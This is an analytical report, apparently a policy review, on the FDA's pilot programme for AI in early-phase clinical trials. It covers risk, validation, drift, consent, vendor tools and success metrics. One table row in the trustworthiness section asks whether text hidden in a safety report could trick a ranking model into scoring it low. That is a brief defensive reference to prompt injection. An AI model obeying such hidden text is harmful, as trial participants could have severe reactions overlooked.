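| Other evidence | The physician's reading of every report | The dose committee's own review and the protocol's rules |
| Model influence | Low | High, unless the committee forms its own view first |
| Consequence of a wrong answer | A severe reaction goes unread for up to two days | A whole group gets a harmful dose, or one too low to work |
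| Model risk | Medium | High |
| What the FDA may request | Part of its list | The whole list and more |
| Suitable test | Old reports that physicians have sorted | Simulated trials in which the true risks are known |
| If the software fails | The physician reads reports in order of arrival | The trial needs a second dosing rule, or it pauses |

The test has to change because old reports can't show whether a recommended dose was right. If the model recommends 40 mg but the patients got 20 mg, nobody knows how they would have fared on 40 mg. In a simulation, the sponsor sets the true risk of each dose, so it can count how often the model recommends a harmful one and compare that rate with the rate for an established statistical design.

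ACRO would also require stronger validation and independent checks for AI that affects doses or eligibility, both of which it classes as high-risk. An error in recruitment software can admit someone the entry criteria should have excluded, and that person could be seriously hurt in a first-in-human study.

### What the NIST framework adds

NIST's 2023 framework has four functions. An organization *governs* AI by setting policies and making particular people responsible. It *maps* each system by describing where people will use it, whom it affects and what could go wrong. It *measures* the risks through testing and monitoring, and *manages* them by fixing, limiting or withdrawing the system.

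Mapping largely overlaps with steps 1 to 3 of the FDA's assessment, and measuring resembles steps 4 to 6. Managing includes step 7 but continues for as long as anyone uses the system. Governing has no equivalent among the seven steps, so a sponsor could assess its ranking model well without deciding who may switch it off.

The framework also describes the traits of trustworthy AI. In its notice, the FDA shortened them to seven terms, which would raise questions like these about the ranking model:

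| Trait | A question for the sponsor |
|---|---|
| Valid | Do severe reactions come near the top in this trial, as they did in the test? |
| Safe | Does the physician still see every report if the software crashes? |
| Secure | Could text hidden in a report trick the model into giving it a low score? |
| Accountable | Which physician is responsible for reading the list? |
| Explainable | Can the physician see which symptoms or results raised a report's score? |
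| Privacy-protective | Does the vendor receive names or other details that it doesn't need? |
| Fair | Do reports about patients who speak little English get suitable scores? |

These traits fill gaps in the FDA's draft, which leaves out cybersecurity and the protection of people in research. But some of them conflict. To check for fairness, for example, the sponsor needs to know which patients speak little English, while privacy is a reason not to collect that information.

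The framework also sets no threshold for compliance. According to Al-Faruque, BIO asked how much documentation a sponsor would need to show it had followed the framework. The US Chamber of Commerce partly answered this by urging the FDA to use existing frameworks and avoid duplicate obligations, as Delaney explained. The FDA could accept the credibility report as evidence of validity and add a short form for the traits the report doesn't cover, which could keep sponsors from describing the same model twice in different terms.

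### Decision support or autonomous decisions

BIO also asked how the FDA would distinguish AI that supports a human decision from AI that decides on its own. Commenters broadly agreed that people should remain responsible for decisions. ACRO wanted the pilot to focus on AI that augments people's decisions, and the Chamber wanted identifiable people to remain accountable for the trial and its participants' safety. The FDA already enforces a similar principle in manufacturing. According to the law firm Dechert, the agency sent a drug maker a warning letter in April 2026 over quality failures caused by reliance on AI-generated documents.

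It is hard to tell whether a person is really making the decision. Suppose three doctors on a dose committee see the model's recommendation, talk for ten minutes and approve it. On paper they made the decision, but the model supplied nearly all the evidence, so its influence is high by the FDA's definition. If the doctors review the patients' reactions and write down a dose before they see the recommendation, the model's influence is much lower. The FDA could ask what the reviewers knew before they saw the model's output, which is more informative than asking whether a human approved it.

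ACRO proposed a useful record for go/no-go decisions. When making each decision, the sponsor would write down the evidence people considered, the model's output, the human reviewer's assessment, the decision and the reasons for it. The same record would work for dose decisions, with the reviewer's assessment written first.

Such records would also show how often people overrule the software. A committee that accepts all 40 of 40 recommendations may have excellent software or may have stopped checking. The sponsor could test whether the committee is checking by including a few plainly wrong recommendations in practice sessions and counting how many it catches.

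### Records, protocols and consent forms

BIO was also concerned about reproducibility. A language model can give different answers to the same input, and a vendor may withdraw a version before the trial that used it ends. An inspector who asks a year later why a report ranked 28th out of 30 may not be able to run the model again. ACRO proposes keeping audit trails that nobody can alter, numbered versions of the data and the model, and a log of what people did in response to each output. The sponsor should also save the outputs, since a later run might produce different ones.

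BIO asked how sponsors should document these decisions in their submissions. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a sponsor may include the credibility report in a submission or meeting package or keep it on file for inspectors, and should agree with the FDA on which to do. ACRO wanted each participant's model card to cover the intended use, data source, performance claims, monitoring and the procedure for returning to an earlier version. It also asked the FDA to clarify how AI-supported outputs may appear in monitoring reports, protocol amendments and submissions.

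#### The protocol

Al-Faruque reported that BIO also asked whether and when to disclose AI use in the protocol. A sensible test is whether the model can affect who enters the trial, what dose participants get or how quickly someone notices they are ill. The ranking model might need one sentence in the safety monitoring plan. A dosing model belongs in the protocol, along with its version, its limits and the name of the group that can overrule it.

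As for BIO's question about amendments, the rules already require a sponsor to submit one for a change to a Phase 1 protocol that significantly affects participants' safety. They list increasing the dose beyond the current protocol as an example.

Software updates are a harder case. If the protocol says version 2 of a model will choose doses, switching to version 3 changes the method even if the list of doses stays the same. The sponsor could plan for this by creating a test set of, say, 200 invented patient groups beforehand and running both versions on it. If the new version recommends a different dose for any group, the sponsor would treat the update as a possible amendment and discuss it with the FDA.

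#### Consent

The FDA's draft doesn't answer BIO's question about consent forms. ACRO wrote that the forms should account for AI and its governance, but did not suggest wording. The Milken Institute pointed out that real-time trials may produce results about participants faster than traditional consent forms were designed for. It asked that the pilot's consent process specifically cover real-time monitoring, and that updated federal guidance make electronic consent the expected default.

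Premier asked for clear frameworks on consent and HIPAA waivers. A waiver lets researchers, under limited conditions, use health records without each patient's permission. Recruitment software may search the records of thousands of people who will never join the trial, and the consent form that participants sign can't cover them.

Participants don't need a technical description. For the ranking model, the consent form could state that software helps sort safety reports and that a doctor reads all of them. For the dosing model, participants would reasonably want to know that software will suggest the dose, who can reject the suggestion, how well the method has performed and what happens if it fails. They should also know whether they can refuse the method. In a dose-escalation trial, they probably couldn't refuse it and still take part, because each group's dose depends on the results from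 earlier groups.

### Drift, updates and rollback

A model's performance can decline even when no one changes the model, a problem called model drift. For example, if a hospital switches to new record software that leaves the "severity" field blank, a ranking model trained on completed fields may rank serious reports lower. The FDA describes one of the main causes of drift, "data drift", as new inputs that differ from the training data. It recommends monitoring performance, with more oversight for riskier models, and repeating parts of the assessment after a significant change.

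Most of that advice, however, concerns manufacturing. The FDA says in its draft that it typically assesses data and model outputs fixed at one point in time, and it uses manufacturing to illustrate how to maintain a model afterward. It pays little attention to models that run for 18 months inside a changing trial. The pilot would be a good chance to fill this gap.

ACRO proposed setting triggers in advance for when someone must review, retrain or withdraw a model. Suppose the ranking model normally puts 95% of severe reactions in its top group, and the sponsor investigates whenever at least three of the last 20 severe reactions fall outside that group. If the rate drops to 80%, any given set of 20 has about a 79% chance of triggering an investigation. If the rate is still 95%, the chance of a false alarm is about 8%.

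A trial with 24 patients, a fifth of whom have a severe reaction, would produce only about five such reactions, so a single early-phase trial may end before this kind of trigger can work. A vendor or contract research organization could combine results from several trials that use the same model. The sponsor can also watch for changes that don't depend on severe reactions, such as a sudden rise in blank fields or a week in which the model ranks nothing as urgent.

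Someone also needs to keep reading the low-ranked reports, or nobody will find out what the model missed. A sponsor that stops reading them to save time loses its best way to detect drift.

When a sponsor deliberately updates an AI tool, it should test the new version on the same cases as the old one before using it, record who approved it, and keep the old version available. For a dosing model, it makes sense to switch versions only between one patient group and the next. ACRO wanted pilot participants to rehearse returning to the earlier version (rollback).

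Rollback solves the problem only if the update caused it. If the hospital's new record system caused it, the earlier version will have the same trouble with the blank fields. The sponsor then needs a way to work without the model. For the ranking tool, that means reading the reports in the order they arrive.

### Tools the sponsor cannot see inside

Many sponsors will buy or rent their AI tools. According to Al-Faruque, PhRMA told the FDA that third-party tools can help companies develop new approaches but pose regulatory challenges, and asked the agency to use the pilot to explore ways to help sponsors choose the right ones.

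Under the FDA's draft guidance, if a developer started from a pre-trained model, the sponsor should specify the pre-training dataset and how the developer built or obtained the model. A small drug company that rents a commercial language model may not be able to get that information. The FDA qualifies these requests with "as applicable" and adjusts them to the risk, but it doesn't explain what a sponsor should do if a vendor refuses to provide the information.

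The outside attestations that ACRO proposed could fill part of the gap, if evaluators test each tool against standards set in advance. But an attestation that a model ranks reports well in lung cancer trials would be little evidence of how the model would perform in a trial in children.

The sponsor could also protect itself with a contract that requires the vendor to keep one version available until the trial ends, give notice of any change, report errors that other customers find, and let FDA inspectors see the logs. The sponsor can also test the software on its own cases without seeing the code. This may be enough for the ranking model, because the physician reads every report anyway. It would be much weaker support for a dosing model, because a rare and dangerous mistake might not show up in a few hundred test cases. If the vendor of a dosing model won't agree to keep a version fixed,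 the sponsor shouldn't use the model to choose doses.

### The FDA's own AI

PhRMA also called for "symmetric expectations," meaning that the FDA should follow the rules it sets for companies. Officials had suggested publicly that the agency might use AI in the pilot, and PhRMA asked it to explain in advance how and when. PhRMA said the FDA's tools should have documented credibility assessments and change control where appropriate, and a person should review their output before it influences a regulatory decision.

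The FDA already uses AI widely. It launched Elsa, a language-model assistant for its staff, in June 2025. Makary told staff in an email that they could use it to speed up the review of clinical protocols, according to RAPS's *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool Elsa*. In December 2025 the FDA reported that more than 70% of its staff used Elsa voluntarily. It also announced AI agents that would help with more complex tasks, including reviews of products before approval.

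In 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0, which lets employees build custom agents, generate documents and analyze data, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026) describes the agency's use of AI in toxicology decisions and in a program that identifies low-risk facilities for shorter inspections. An official at that meeting said fully AI-run inspections were still theoretical.

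The FDA says that Elsa does not train on data that companies submit, and that its experts verify all inputs, analysis and uses of the output. This verification matches PhRMA's request for human review, but it doesn't amount to the documented assessment and change control that PhRMA also wanted. Most of the staff use Elsa, and outsiders have no way to know how thoroughly people check it.

Symmetry wouldn't require the same paperwork for every use of AI. Under the FDA's own approach, Elsa has little influence when a reviewer uses it to find a page in a protocol and then reads that page. It has a great deal of influence when the reviewer relies on its summary to decide within 30 days whether a first-in-human trial is safe. Trial participants could be hurt if that summary omits an abnormal liver result from an animal study.

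Governance matters more in real-time trials, where the FDA's systems could find a safety signal before the sponsor does. ACRO asked what would happen in that case. It wanted the agency to publish a response procedure before the pilot starts and to provide a "safe harbor" for sponsors that act promptly and in good faith after the FDA notifies them. Change control also matters. If the FDA updates its software halfway through a trial and alerts double, the sponsor needs to know whether the increase reflects new safety concerns about the drug or more sensitive software.

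It is also unclear who would answer these questions. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) cited a Bipartisan Policy Center count in which the FDA's reported uses of AI rose 148% between 2024 and 2025. Diamantas, then acting commissioner, called AI a top priority. But Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had all left. Fakhouri, who now works for the contract research organization Parexel, told Bilodeau that the leadership and governance of agency-wide AI efforts were unclear.

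Under an executive order, federal agencies now use "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", as the FDA (2026) explains on its website. If the FDA publishes the pilot's selection criteria, they may not contain the term "AI", so a search for that term could miss them.

### Patients, investigators and ethics boards

The Milken Institute argued that technical teams should not govern the AI alone. Its letter lists decisions that directly affect participants: which safety signals set off an alert, which results count as meaningful, whom recruitment software contacts first, and what investigators see in real time.

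Governing these tools requires value judgments as well as technical skill, as the choice of an alert threshold shows. Suppose a sensitive setting catches nine out of ten dangerous reactions but calls 20 healthy participants back for unnecessary blood tests, while a stricter setting catches eight and calls back four. A statistician can calculate those numbers but has no special authority to decide whether catching one more reaction is worth 16 extra hospital visits. People who have been through cancer treatment may weigh the visits differently from the sponsor, and a community doctor will know whether the clinic can handle them.

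The institute wanted the FDA to set four conditions for joining the pilot. Each trial would have a documented plan for involving patients and the community in AI governance. Its organizers would gather patients' views using the FDA's existing guidance on patient-focused drug development. Patient advocates and community investigators would have seats on the pilot's governing bodies. Pilot participants would share their AI governance practices through existing organizations such as Duke-Margolis.

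ACRO agreed that patient groups should have a continuing role and suggested choosing groups that represent the disease each trial studies. These groups and the investigators would join formal reviews of drift, incidents and changes that could affect participants' risk. This would give them more influence than an advisory meeting before launch, when the important problems have yet to appear.

A patient advocate with a seat on a committee can't detect a flawed test by reading a model card, and a sponsor could use the advocate's presence to make a decision look more acceptable. Advocates would need plain-language reports of missed reactions and false alarms, payment for their time, and the right to have an objection recorded. Urgent safety decisions should stay with doctors who can act the same day.

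Ethics boards, unlike advocates, have the formal power to block a trial, but few have much experience with AI. The Milken Institute asked for the federal Office for Human Research Protections and the association that accredits research protection programs to help prepare them by developing training and updating accreditation standards during the pilot.

Board members wouldn't need training in AI engineering. The sponsor could give them a two-page summary of the credibility assessment that covers what the model does, the worst plausible error, who can overrule the model and what participants will be told. For the ranking model, the board might only need to confirm that a physician reads every report. For the dosing model, it should expect simulation results and a stopping rule. Hospitals could also rely on one experienced board for the whole trial, so that four boards don't each have to learn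 the subject.

### The burden on small sponsors

A large drug company can give most of this work to existing staff, but a biotech company with 15 employees may have nobody who can do it.

A small company may lack the data as well as the money. To be 95% confident that the ranking model misses fewer than 5% of severe reactions, a sponsor would need to see it catch about 59 in a row. At about five severe reactions per trial, that would take 12 trials. Most small companies will never run that many, so they have to rely on evidence from a vendor, a contract research organization or a shared set of test cases.

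ACRO's proposal for a single review of each tool would therefore help small sponsors most. Suppose a full assessment takes 500 hours, and checking an already assessed tool for a new trial takes 100. Five companies working separately would spend 2,500 hours. With one shared assessment, the work would take 1,000 hours in total, and a company's own share could be as little as 100.

Finding the right office at the FDA also takes effort. Besides formal meetings, the FDA lists at least eight routes for discussing AI, and the right one depends on what the model does. A company with a dosing model might go to the program for model-informed drug development, while one with an unusual AI-based trial design might need another program. A single contact for the pilot would spare small companies from having to work out which route to use.

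The Chamber wanted participation in the pilot to be voluntary and open to small sponsors, with demands scaled to the risk of each use. It also asked the FDA to turn any lessons into guidance through public comment so that they didn't become unofficial standards. Such standards may be hard to avoid. Small companies benefit most from templates and worked examples, but once the FDA has accepted one company's template, others will probably copy it whether or not the agency calls it a standard.

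The FDA can limit the burden without lowering its standards for dangerous uses. For a tool like the ranking model, it could ask for a model card, a modest test and a promise that a physician will read every report. A dosing model should meet the full requirements whatever the size of the company, because a wrong dose is just as dangerous in a small company's trial. A company that can't meet them can still run its trial with an established dosing method and use AI for something less risky.

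## Measuring whether the pilot worked

The FDA needs to decide what counts as success before the pilot produces results. Its *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026) asks at length what to measure but sets no thresholds. Al-Faruque reports that BIO warned that poorly defined performance metrics and unclear success criteria could keep sponsors from taking part.

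Duke-Margolis recommended that the FDA use the same core metrics throughout the pilot. This would stop each company from choosing whichever measure made its own software look best. Its examples of core metrics were trial efficiency, transition time, the quality and timeliness of decisions, and the validity of the AI system. They did not include participant safety, fairness or trust, which the FDA had also asked about.

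### Trial speed

ACRO suggested that each participant name one primary interval in advance. In its example, the interval starts when Phase 1 reaches its main completion date or a planned interim analysis. It ends when the Phase 2 protocol is final and the sponsor has made its first visit to prepare a Phase 2 site.

Naming a single interval prevents sponsors from picking a lucky result. If a sponsor tracks ten unrelated intervals, each with a 5% chance of looking much faster by luck, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one "improvement".

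Even a well-chosen interval can mislead if the pilot is short. Suppose ten trials finish Phase 1 on the same day, and their sponsors take 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14 months to get ready for Phase 2. If the FDA writes its report after six months, only the four fastest will be ready, and their average will be 4.5 months. The average for all ten will be 7.8 months. If earlier trials also took 7.8 months, AI would appear to have cut the wait by more than 40% even though it had no effect. The FDA can avoid this error by reporting the share of all trials that were ready within six months, which is four in ten in this example.

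Drugs that never reach Phase 2 have no such interval, so the FDA should count them separately. A prompt, well-founded decision to stop a drug is also a good result.

A sponsor can also shorten the interval by spending more. ACRO would let sponsors report Phase 2 planning that they began "at risk", before the Phase 1 results were complete, if they had set conditions for going ahead and for reversing course. That may be sensible, but it doesn't require AI. Timing each activity separately, such as finishing the protocol and activating sites, would help show where the software made a difference. ACRO also suggested tracking staff time per enrolled participant and cost per activated site, which would show whether a trial had sped up only because the vendor sent engineers to help.

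#### Results by type of site

In its FasterCures letter, the Milken Institute asked for enrollment rate and speed by type of site, including academic medical centers, community health systems and independent sites. It argued that speeding up sites that were already fast would do little for the wider system.

The overall average enrollment time can fall even when no site has become faster. Suppose academic centers take 20 days to enroll a suitable patient and community hospitals take 50. If each group enrolls half the participants, the average is 35 days. If academic centers enroll 80% of participants during the pilot and both groups' times stay the same, the average drops to 26 days.

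The institute also wanted the site activation timeline, protocol deviations and data completeness broken down in this way. Low completeness at community hospitals could be a sign that they lack staff or suitable computer systems, and an average dominated by large centers would hide it.

For the first trials, ACRO thought the FDA might reasonably measure whether the new processes work, instead of expecting the whole trial to get shorter. The FDA has already met a version of that standard by validating signals from AstraZeneca's trial. Feasibility is a fair test for a new data link, but a pilot that tested only feasibility would not show that anyone had benefited.

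### Decision quality

A faster decision is better if people have the same evidence and judge it just as well, but it may be worse if they save time by deciding with less evidence.

Suppose a company will continue with a cancer drug if at least 30% of patients respond. It enrolls two patients a month and can decide after either 10 or 30 patients.

| | Decide after 10 patients | Decide after 30 patients |
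|---|---|---|
| Time to enroll them | 5 months | 15 months |
| Chance of continuing with a weak drug that helps 15% of patients | 18% | 3% |
| Chance of dropping a good drug that helps 40% of patients | 17% | 9% |

The early decision would come ten months sooner, but the company would be about six times as likely to continue with the weak drug and almost twice as likely to drop the good one. If the FDA measured only speed, it would count this as an improvement. A better measure of timeliness is the time between the planned evidence becoming available and the decision. ACRO's list of metrics included time from data availability, along with the strength of the evidence and consistency with criteria set in advance.

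#### Recording each decision

ACRO said the main risk in judging go/no-go decisions is mistaking speed for quality. To address this, it proposed the five-part record described earlier, arguing that without such a record nobody could evaluate the quality of the decision, even in hindsight. People who know how a drug turned out tend to remember the early evidence as clearer than it was.

The same form would work for a decision about the dose:

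| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence considered | Six patients took 40 mg. One had a severe reaction, and two had mildly abnormal liver tests |
| Model output | Raise the dose to 60 mg, with an estimated 24% risk of a severe reaction |
| Human assessment, written before seeing the output | Stay at 40 mg until the liver results are clearer |
| Decision | Treat three more patients at 40 mg |
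| Reasons | The model does not use mild liver abnormalities |

An independent panel could later read the records of each decision, without knowing what happened to the drug, and judge whether the decision followed from the evidence and the protocol. The FDA could then compare the share of sound decisions made with and without AI. This measure favors people who write well, and a committee might invent reasons after deciding. Time-stamped entries would make that harder, but the panel would still need to look for missing evidence as well as poor reasoning.

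#### Agreement with experts

The FDA also asked how to assess agreement between AI-supported and traditional decisions. ACRO suggested comparing the two on past cases that the AI had not seen, and deciding in advance how to settle disagreements. If the AI did worse than the usual process, it would not progress beyond the pilot.

The overall rate at which the software agrees with experts can be a very poor measure of its value. Suppose experts chose to continue in 45 of 50 past decisions. Software that always recommended continuing would agree with them 90% of the time but be useless for the five decisions that mattered most. Even complete agreement wouldn't prove the software valuable, because software that copies the experts also copies their mistakes. The FDA would learn more if outside reviewers studied each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the software.

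#### Why late-stage failures cannot judge the pilot

Better early decisions should eventually reduce Phase 3 failures, and the FDA asked how to measure this. The results would come far too late for a pilot lasting about a year. Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026).

Even if the FDA waited for approval decisions, a small pilot would include too few drugs to show whether AI improved the approval rate. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 eventually reaches the market. If AI doubled that rate, ten drugs from the pilot would still have a 38% chance of producing no more than one approval. Ten drugs with the usual approval rate would have a 26% chance of producing two or more, so the agency could easily mistake a success for a failure, or the reverse.

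A low failure rate can also come from excessive caution. A company that takes only its safest drug into Phase 3 may have no failures but may have abandoned several drugs that would have worked. ACRO advised against relying solely on late-stage results and suggested earlier indicators, including consistent dose selection, agreement between early signals and later findings, and fewer avoidable protocol amendments. The FDA could collect data on dose selection and amendments during the pilot, but comparing early signals with later findings would require some follow-up.

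### Participant safety

For safety monitoring, ACRO proposed timing each stage between an event and the response to it. Timing the stages separately shows what the software changed. In this example, entry is the slowest stage.

| Stage | Days before the pilot | Days if AI halves coding and review | Days if staff enter events twice as fast, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to entry | 6 | 6 | 3 |
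| Entry to coding | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Coding to review | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Review to action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9.5 | 9 |

The AI saves 2.5 of the 12 days, or about 21%. Faster entry saves more. If a hospital made both changes and reported only the total, the software might get credit for time the hospital saved through faster entry. A vendor could also measure only the time from entry to review and advertise a 50% improvement, even though the participant's doctors still waited more than a week to act.

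ACRO referred to the FDA's specified 24-hour window for sending a signal after data are first captured. A trial could meet that target every time even if staff took six days to record each event.

Lindus Health's *An AI pilot is only as good as the data pipeline* similarly recommended reporting the quality and speed of the data separately from the performance of the model. Lindus, a CRO that also develops treatments, noted that a common benchmark for entering data is 24 to 48 hours after a visit, but actual times vary widely and companies rarely report them for individual trials. It also wanted the FDA to analyze tools built into a data-collection platform separately from those added to one. Lindus sells a built-in tool and predicts that such tools will do better on data speed and quality, so the comparison could help its business. The FDA could report data and model performance separately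 without accepting that prediction.

#### Alerts and missed signals

Software can detect more problems by raising more alerts, so the FDA needs to count both missed problems and false alerts. Suppose the software checks 1,000 participant-weeks, each covering one participant for one week, and a serious problem occurs in 2% of them. It detects 90% of these problems (its sensitivity) and raises no alert in 95% of the weeks without a problem (its specificity).

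| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts are true, or about 27%. This share, called the positive predictive value, is low because problem-free weeks are so common that even a 5% error rate produces many false alarms. If a physician needs 30 minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes about 34 hours, including nearly 25 hours on false alarms.

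That may be worth it to find 18 serious problems, especially if the software finds them earlier than people would. ACRO suggested reporting alert burden relative to the time participants spend at risk, and here it is 6.7 alerts per 100 participant-weeks. The FDA could compare that figure across trials of different lengths, but it should report missed problems beside it. If the vendor made the software less sensitive, so that it detected 70% of problems with 99% specificity, it would raise only about 24 alerts, 59% of them true. Physicians would be happier with fewer alerts, but the software would miss six problems instead of two.

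The positive predictive value also depends on how common serious problems are in the trial. If they occurred in 10% of participant-weeks, the original software would have a positive predictive value of 67% with no improvement. A company could therefore make its tool look better by testing it on sicker patients.

Missed signals are harder to count because nobody receives an alert about them. Lindus recommended looking for them among events that people identify later. If reviewers checked a random 100 of the 933 weeks without an alert, they would have only about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the two missed problems. In a small trial, someone should review all the weeks rather than a sample.

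#### Side effects and data quality

The number of side effects is a poor measure of whether AI made a trial safer. Lindus pointed out that AI tools don't reduce side effects, though they may help people detect them and respond. Better detection can raise the recorded number. If staff used to record 20 of 30 mild reactions and now record 28, the trial will appear 40% more harmful. Better detection can also raise the number of recorded protocol deviations, so the FDA should ask how quickly staff found and corrected each one.

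A count of zero can be just as misleading. If none of 20 participants has a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. At that rate, a group of 20 would have no severe reactions about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

This is a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. Even if nobody in a sponsor's AI-assisted trial had a severe reaction, the sponsor could not conclude that the drug or the software was safe.

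ACRO would measure data quality by missing fields, errors, unresolved queries and how often staff discover too late that a participant was ineligible. Software could achieve a high completeness score by filling gaps with guesses, so the FDA should compare a sample of entries with the original records.

The Milken Institute asked whether sponsors needed all the data they collected. It cited research by Tufts and TransCelerate, an industry group, that classed about 30% of trial procedures as non-core or nonessential. It proposed measuring the share of data items for which the sponsor had documented a use in decision-making. This measure would discourage needless collection, but sponsors could write a vague justification for everything. For each item, the FDA could ask the sponsor which decision might change without it.

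### Model performance

ACRO's most important point about model performance was that the right metric depends on the context of use. A single dashboard for every AI tool in the pilot would not be informative.

| Use | A suitable measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Finding eligible patients | Share of eligible patients the tool finds, and share of its suggestions that are right | Reviewers may never check the patients it rejected |
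| Detecting safety problems | Missed problems and alerts per 100 participant-weeks | Problems that nobody recognized don't count as missed |
| Suggesting doses | Share of simulated trials in which it recommends a harmful dose | The simulated drugs may be simpler than real ones |
| Predicting a patient's score | Average size and direction of its errors | Good predictions for typical patients can hide bad ones for unusual patients |

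Overall accuracy is often the worst choice of measure. In the alert example, the software is right in 949 of 1,000 participant-weeks, an accuracy of 94.9%. Software that never raised an alert would detect nothing, yet its accuracy would be higher, at 98%.

ACRO also listed AUROC, a common measure for software that ranks cases. It is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen real problem a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Even a high AUROC, such as 0.95, doesn't show how many alerts physicians would receive, because that depends on the score at which the software raises an alert.

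For numerical predictions, ACRO suggested mean absolute error, the average distance between the prediction and the result. This measure doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low. Suppose two digital-twin models each miss patients' scores by 3 points on average. If one model's errors go in both directions, they will largely cancel out across a group, but if the other model always predicts too much decline, it will make a useless drug look 3 points better than no treatment. The sponsor should therefore also report the average of the errors with their plus or minus signs kept.

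One average for the whole pilot can also hide a decline over time. A tool that catches 95% of reactions in the first half and 75% in the second averages 85% if both halves have the same number of reactions. The FDA should ask for results by quarter and by software version. ACRO wanted participants to also test tools on missing or inconsistent data, and to state the populations, sites and periods for which the results don't hold.

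### Fairness

For the pilot to be fair, people should have a fair chance to join a trial, and the software should work well for the different kinds of people in it.

#### Who gets into the trial

To measure access, the Milken Institute would compare the people a trial recruits and retains with the people who have the disease. If 30% of patients with a certain cancer are over 75, a representative trial of 20 would include about six of them. A trial with only two should prompt questions, because the chance of random selection producing two or fewer is less than 4%. The chance of four or fewer is about 24%, so a small shortfall in one trial is weak evidence of an access problem.

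A poor match between participants and patients may also have a good explanation. The sponsor of a first-in-human trial may exclude frail patients for their safety, and a study of healthy volunteers has no patient population to match. The FDA could learn more by counting people at each stage of recruitment. If the software finds older patients as often as younger ones but doctors rarely invite the older patients, changing the software won't help.

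The institute also proposed checking whether sponsors used real-world data to broaden the entry criteria for Phase 2. Sponsors would then get credit for improving access later, even if Phase 1 had to be narrow, though they should not get credit for admitting people whom the Phase 1 results showed to be at particular risk.

#### Whether the software works equally well

ACRO recommended choosing subgroup measures in advance, setting a limit on acceptable differences, and deciding what to do if a tool exceeds it. It acknowledged that early-phase trials are too small for firm conclusions about subgroups, but wanted participants to collect the figures and use them to generate hypotheses.

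Subgroups of 10 people would provide almost no evidence for a claim that the software "worked equally well for women and men." If nobody in a subgroup that size has a severe reaction, the true rate of severe reactions could still be as high as about 26%. Judging the software is even harder, because only the people who have reactions can show whether it detects them. If two of the 10 have a severe reaction and the software detects both, its true detection rate could still be as low as 22%.

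Small samples can also make a fair tool look unfair. Suppose a tool catches 90% of reactions in every group, and a trial has five groups with two reactions each. The tool has a 65% chance of missing at least one reaction, which would make its detection rate in that group appear to be 50% or lower. A strict limit on differences between groups would therefore often reject a fair tool by chance.

The FDA should use such results to decide what to investigate next, and combine results from trials that use the same tool before judging it. Even ten trials with subgroups this small would provide only about 20 severe reactions per subgroup. If the software caught 18 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Recruitment software is easier to test for fairness because researchers can check it on thousands of past patient charts without waiting for anyone to become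 ill.

### Trust

Trust matters because staff may ignore software they don't trust, and patients may refuse to join a trial that uses it. ACRO suggested combining surveys with records of how people use each tool. It distinguished software that is merely available from software that staff actively use.

The Milken Institute asked for separate ratings from different types of site and for particular attention to participants from underrepresented populations. It expected lack of trust to matter most at community sites, whose investigators and patients have had little part in designing or testing the tools. It also proposed checking whether a site could keep using the software after the pilot without ongoing technical help.

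A survey can easily exaggerate trust if people who distrust the software don't answer. Suppose 40 staff members receive a survey, 20 reply, and 18 of those say they trust the software. That is 90% of those who replied, but if the others didn't reply because they had stopped using the software, the true figure could be 45%. Surveys of trial participants have a similar problem, since they miss anyone who refused to join because of the AI. Sites should also ask people who decline to join a few simple questions.

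The FDA should also measure how often staff follow the software's correct and incorrect suggestions, because higher trust isn't always better. A team that follows 90% of the correct suggestions and 85% of the wrong ones trusts the software too much. Another team that follows 85% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones uses it much better, even though that team may rate the software lower.

Explanations can help people tell good advice from bad, but what they need to know depends on their role. Lindus noted that an investigator needs to know which data triggered an alert, while a data monitoring committee needs to know the model's performance and known failures. The pilot could test explanations by showing investigators several alerts and asking them to identify the cause of each, which would reveal more than asking whether they found the explanations clear.

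### What to compare the results with

All these measures need a comparison, and each possible comparison has its own bias.

| Comparator | What the FDA would compare | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | The tool's result with a target | The target may be too easy, and the trial might have met it without AI |
| Historical baseline | The trial with earlier periods or earlier trials | Other conditions may have changed |
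| Concurrent trials | Trials with and without AI at the same time | Companies that choose AI may have more money, better data or easier trials |
| Stepped rollout | Sites that have started using the tool with sites still waiting | Staff may share new habits, and later patients may receive higher doses |
| Simulation | The real trial with a model of what would have happened without AI | The result depends on the model's assumptions |

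ACRO would make the threshold in the credibility assessment plan the primary comparison, followed by the trial's own historical baseline and then matched concurrent trials or simulation. That order works for deciding whether a tool is good enough to use, but not for deciding whether AI improved the trial. If the target is to review reports within three days and staff already did so in two, a tool could meet the threshold and still slow the review.

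Historical baselines are convenient but unstable. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) reports that the gaps between trials added 32 months to a typical drug program at their 2022 peak, after the pandemic, and later fell to 17 months. A pilot that started at the peak could have seemed to cut the gaps almost in half even if it had no effect. IQVIA then reported a three-month increase in 2026, which could have made a useful tool appear ineffective.

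The FDA has also clarified what manufacturing data companies must submit before a first-in-human trial, and it estimates that submitting only the necessary data can save 6 to 12 months. If a sponsor takes less time to start a trial in 2027 than it did in 2024, this change, rather than the pilot, could explain the whole difference.

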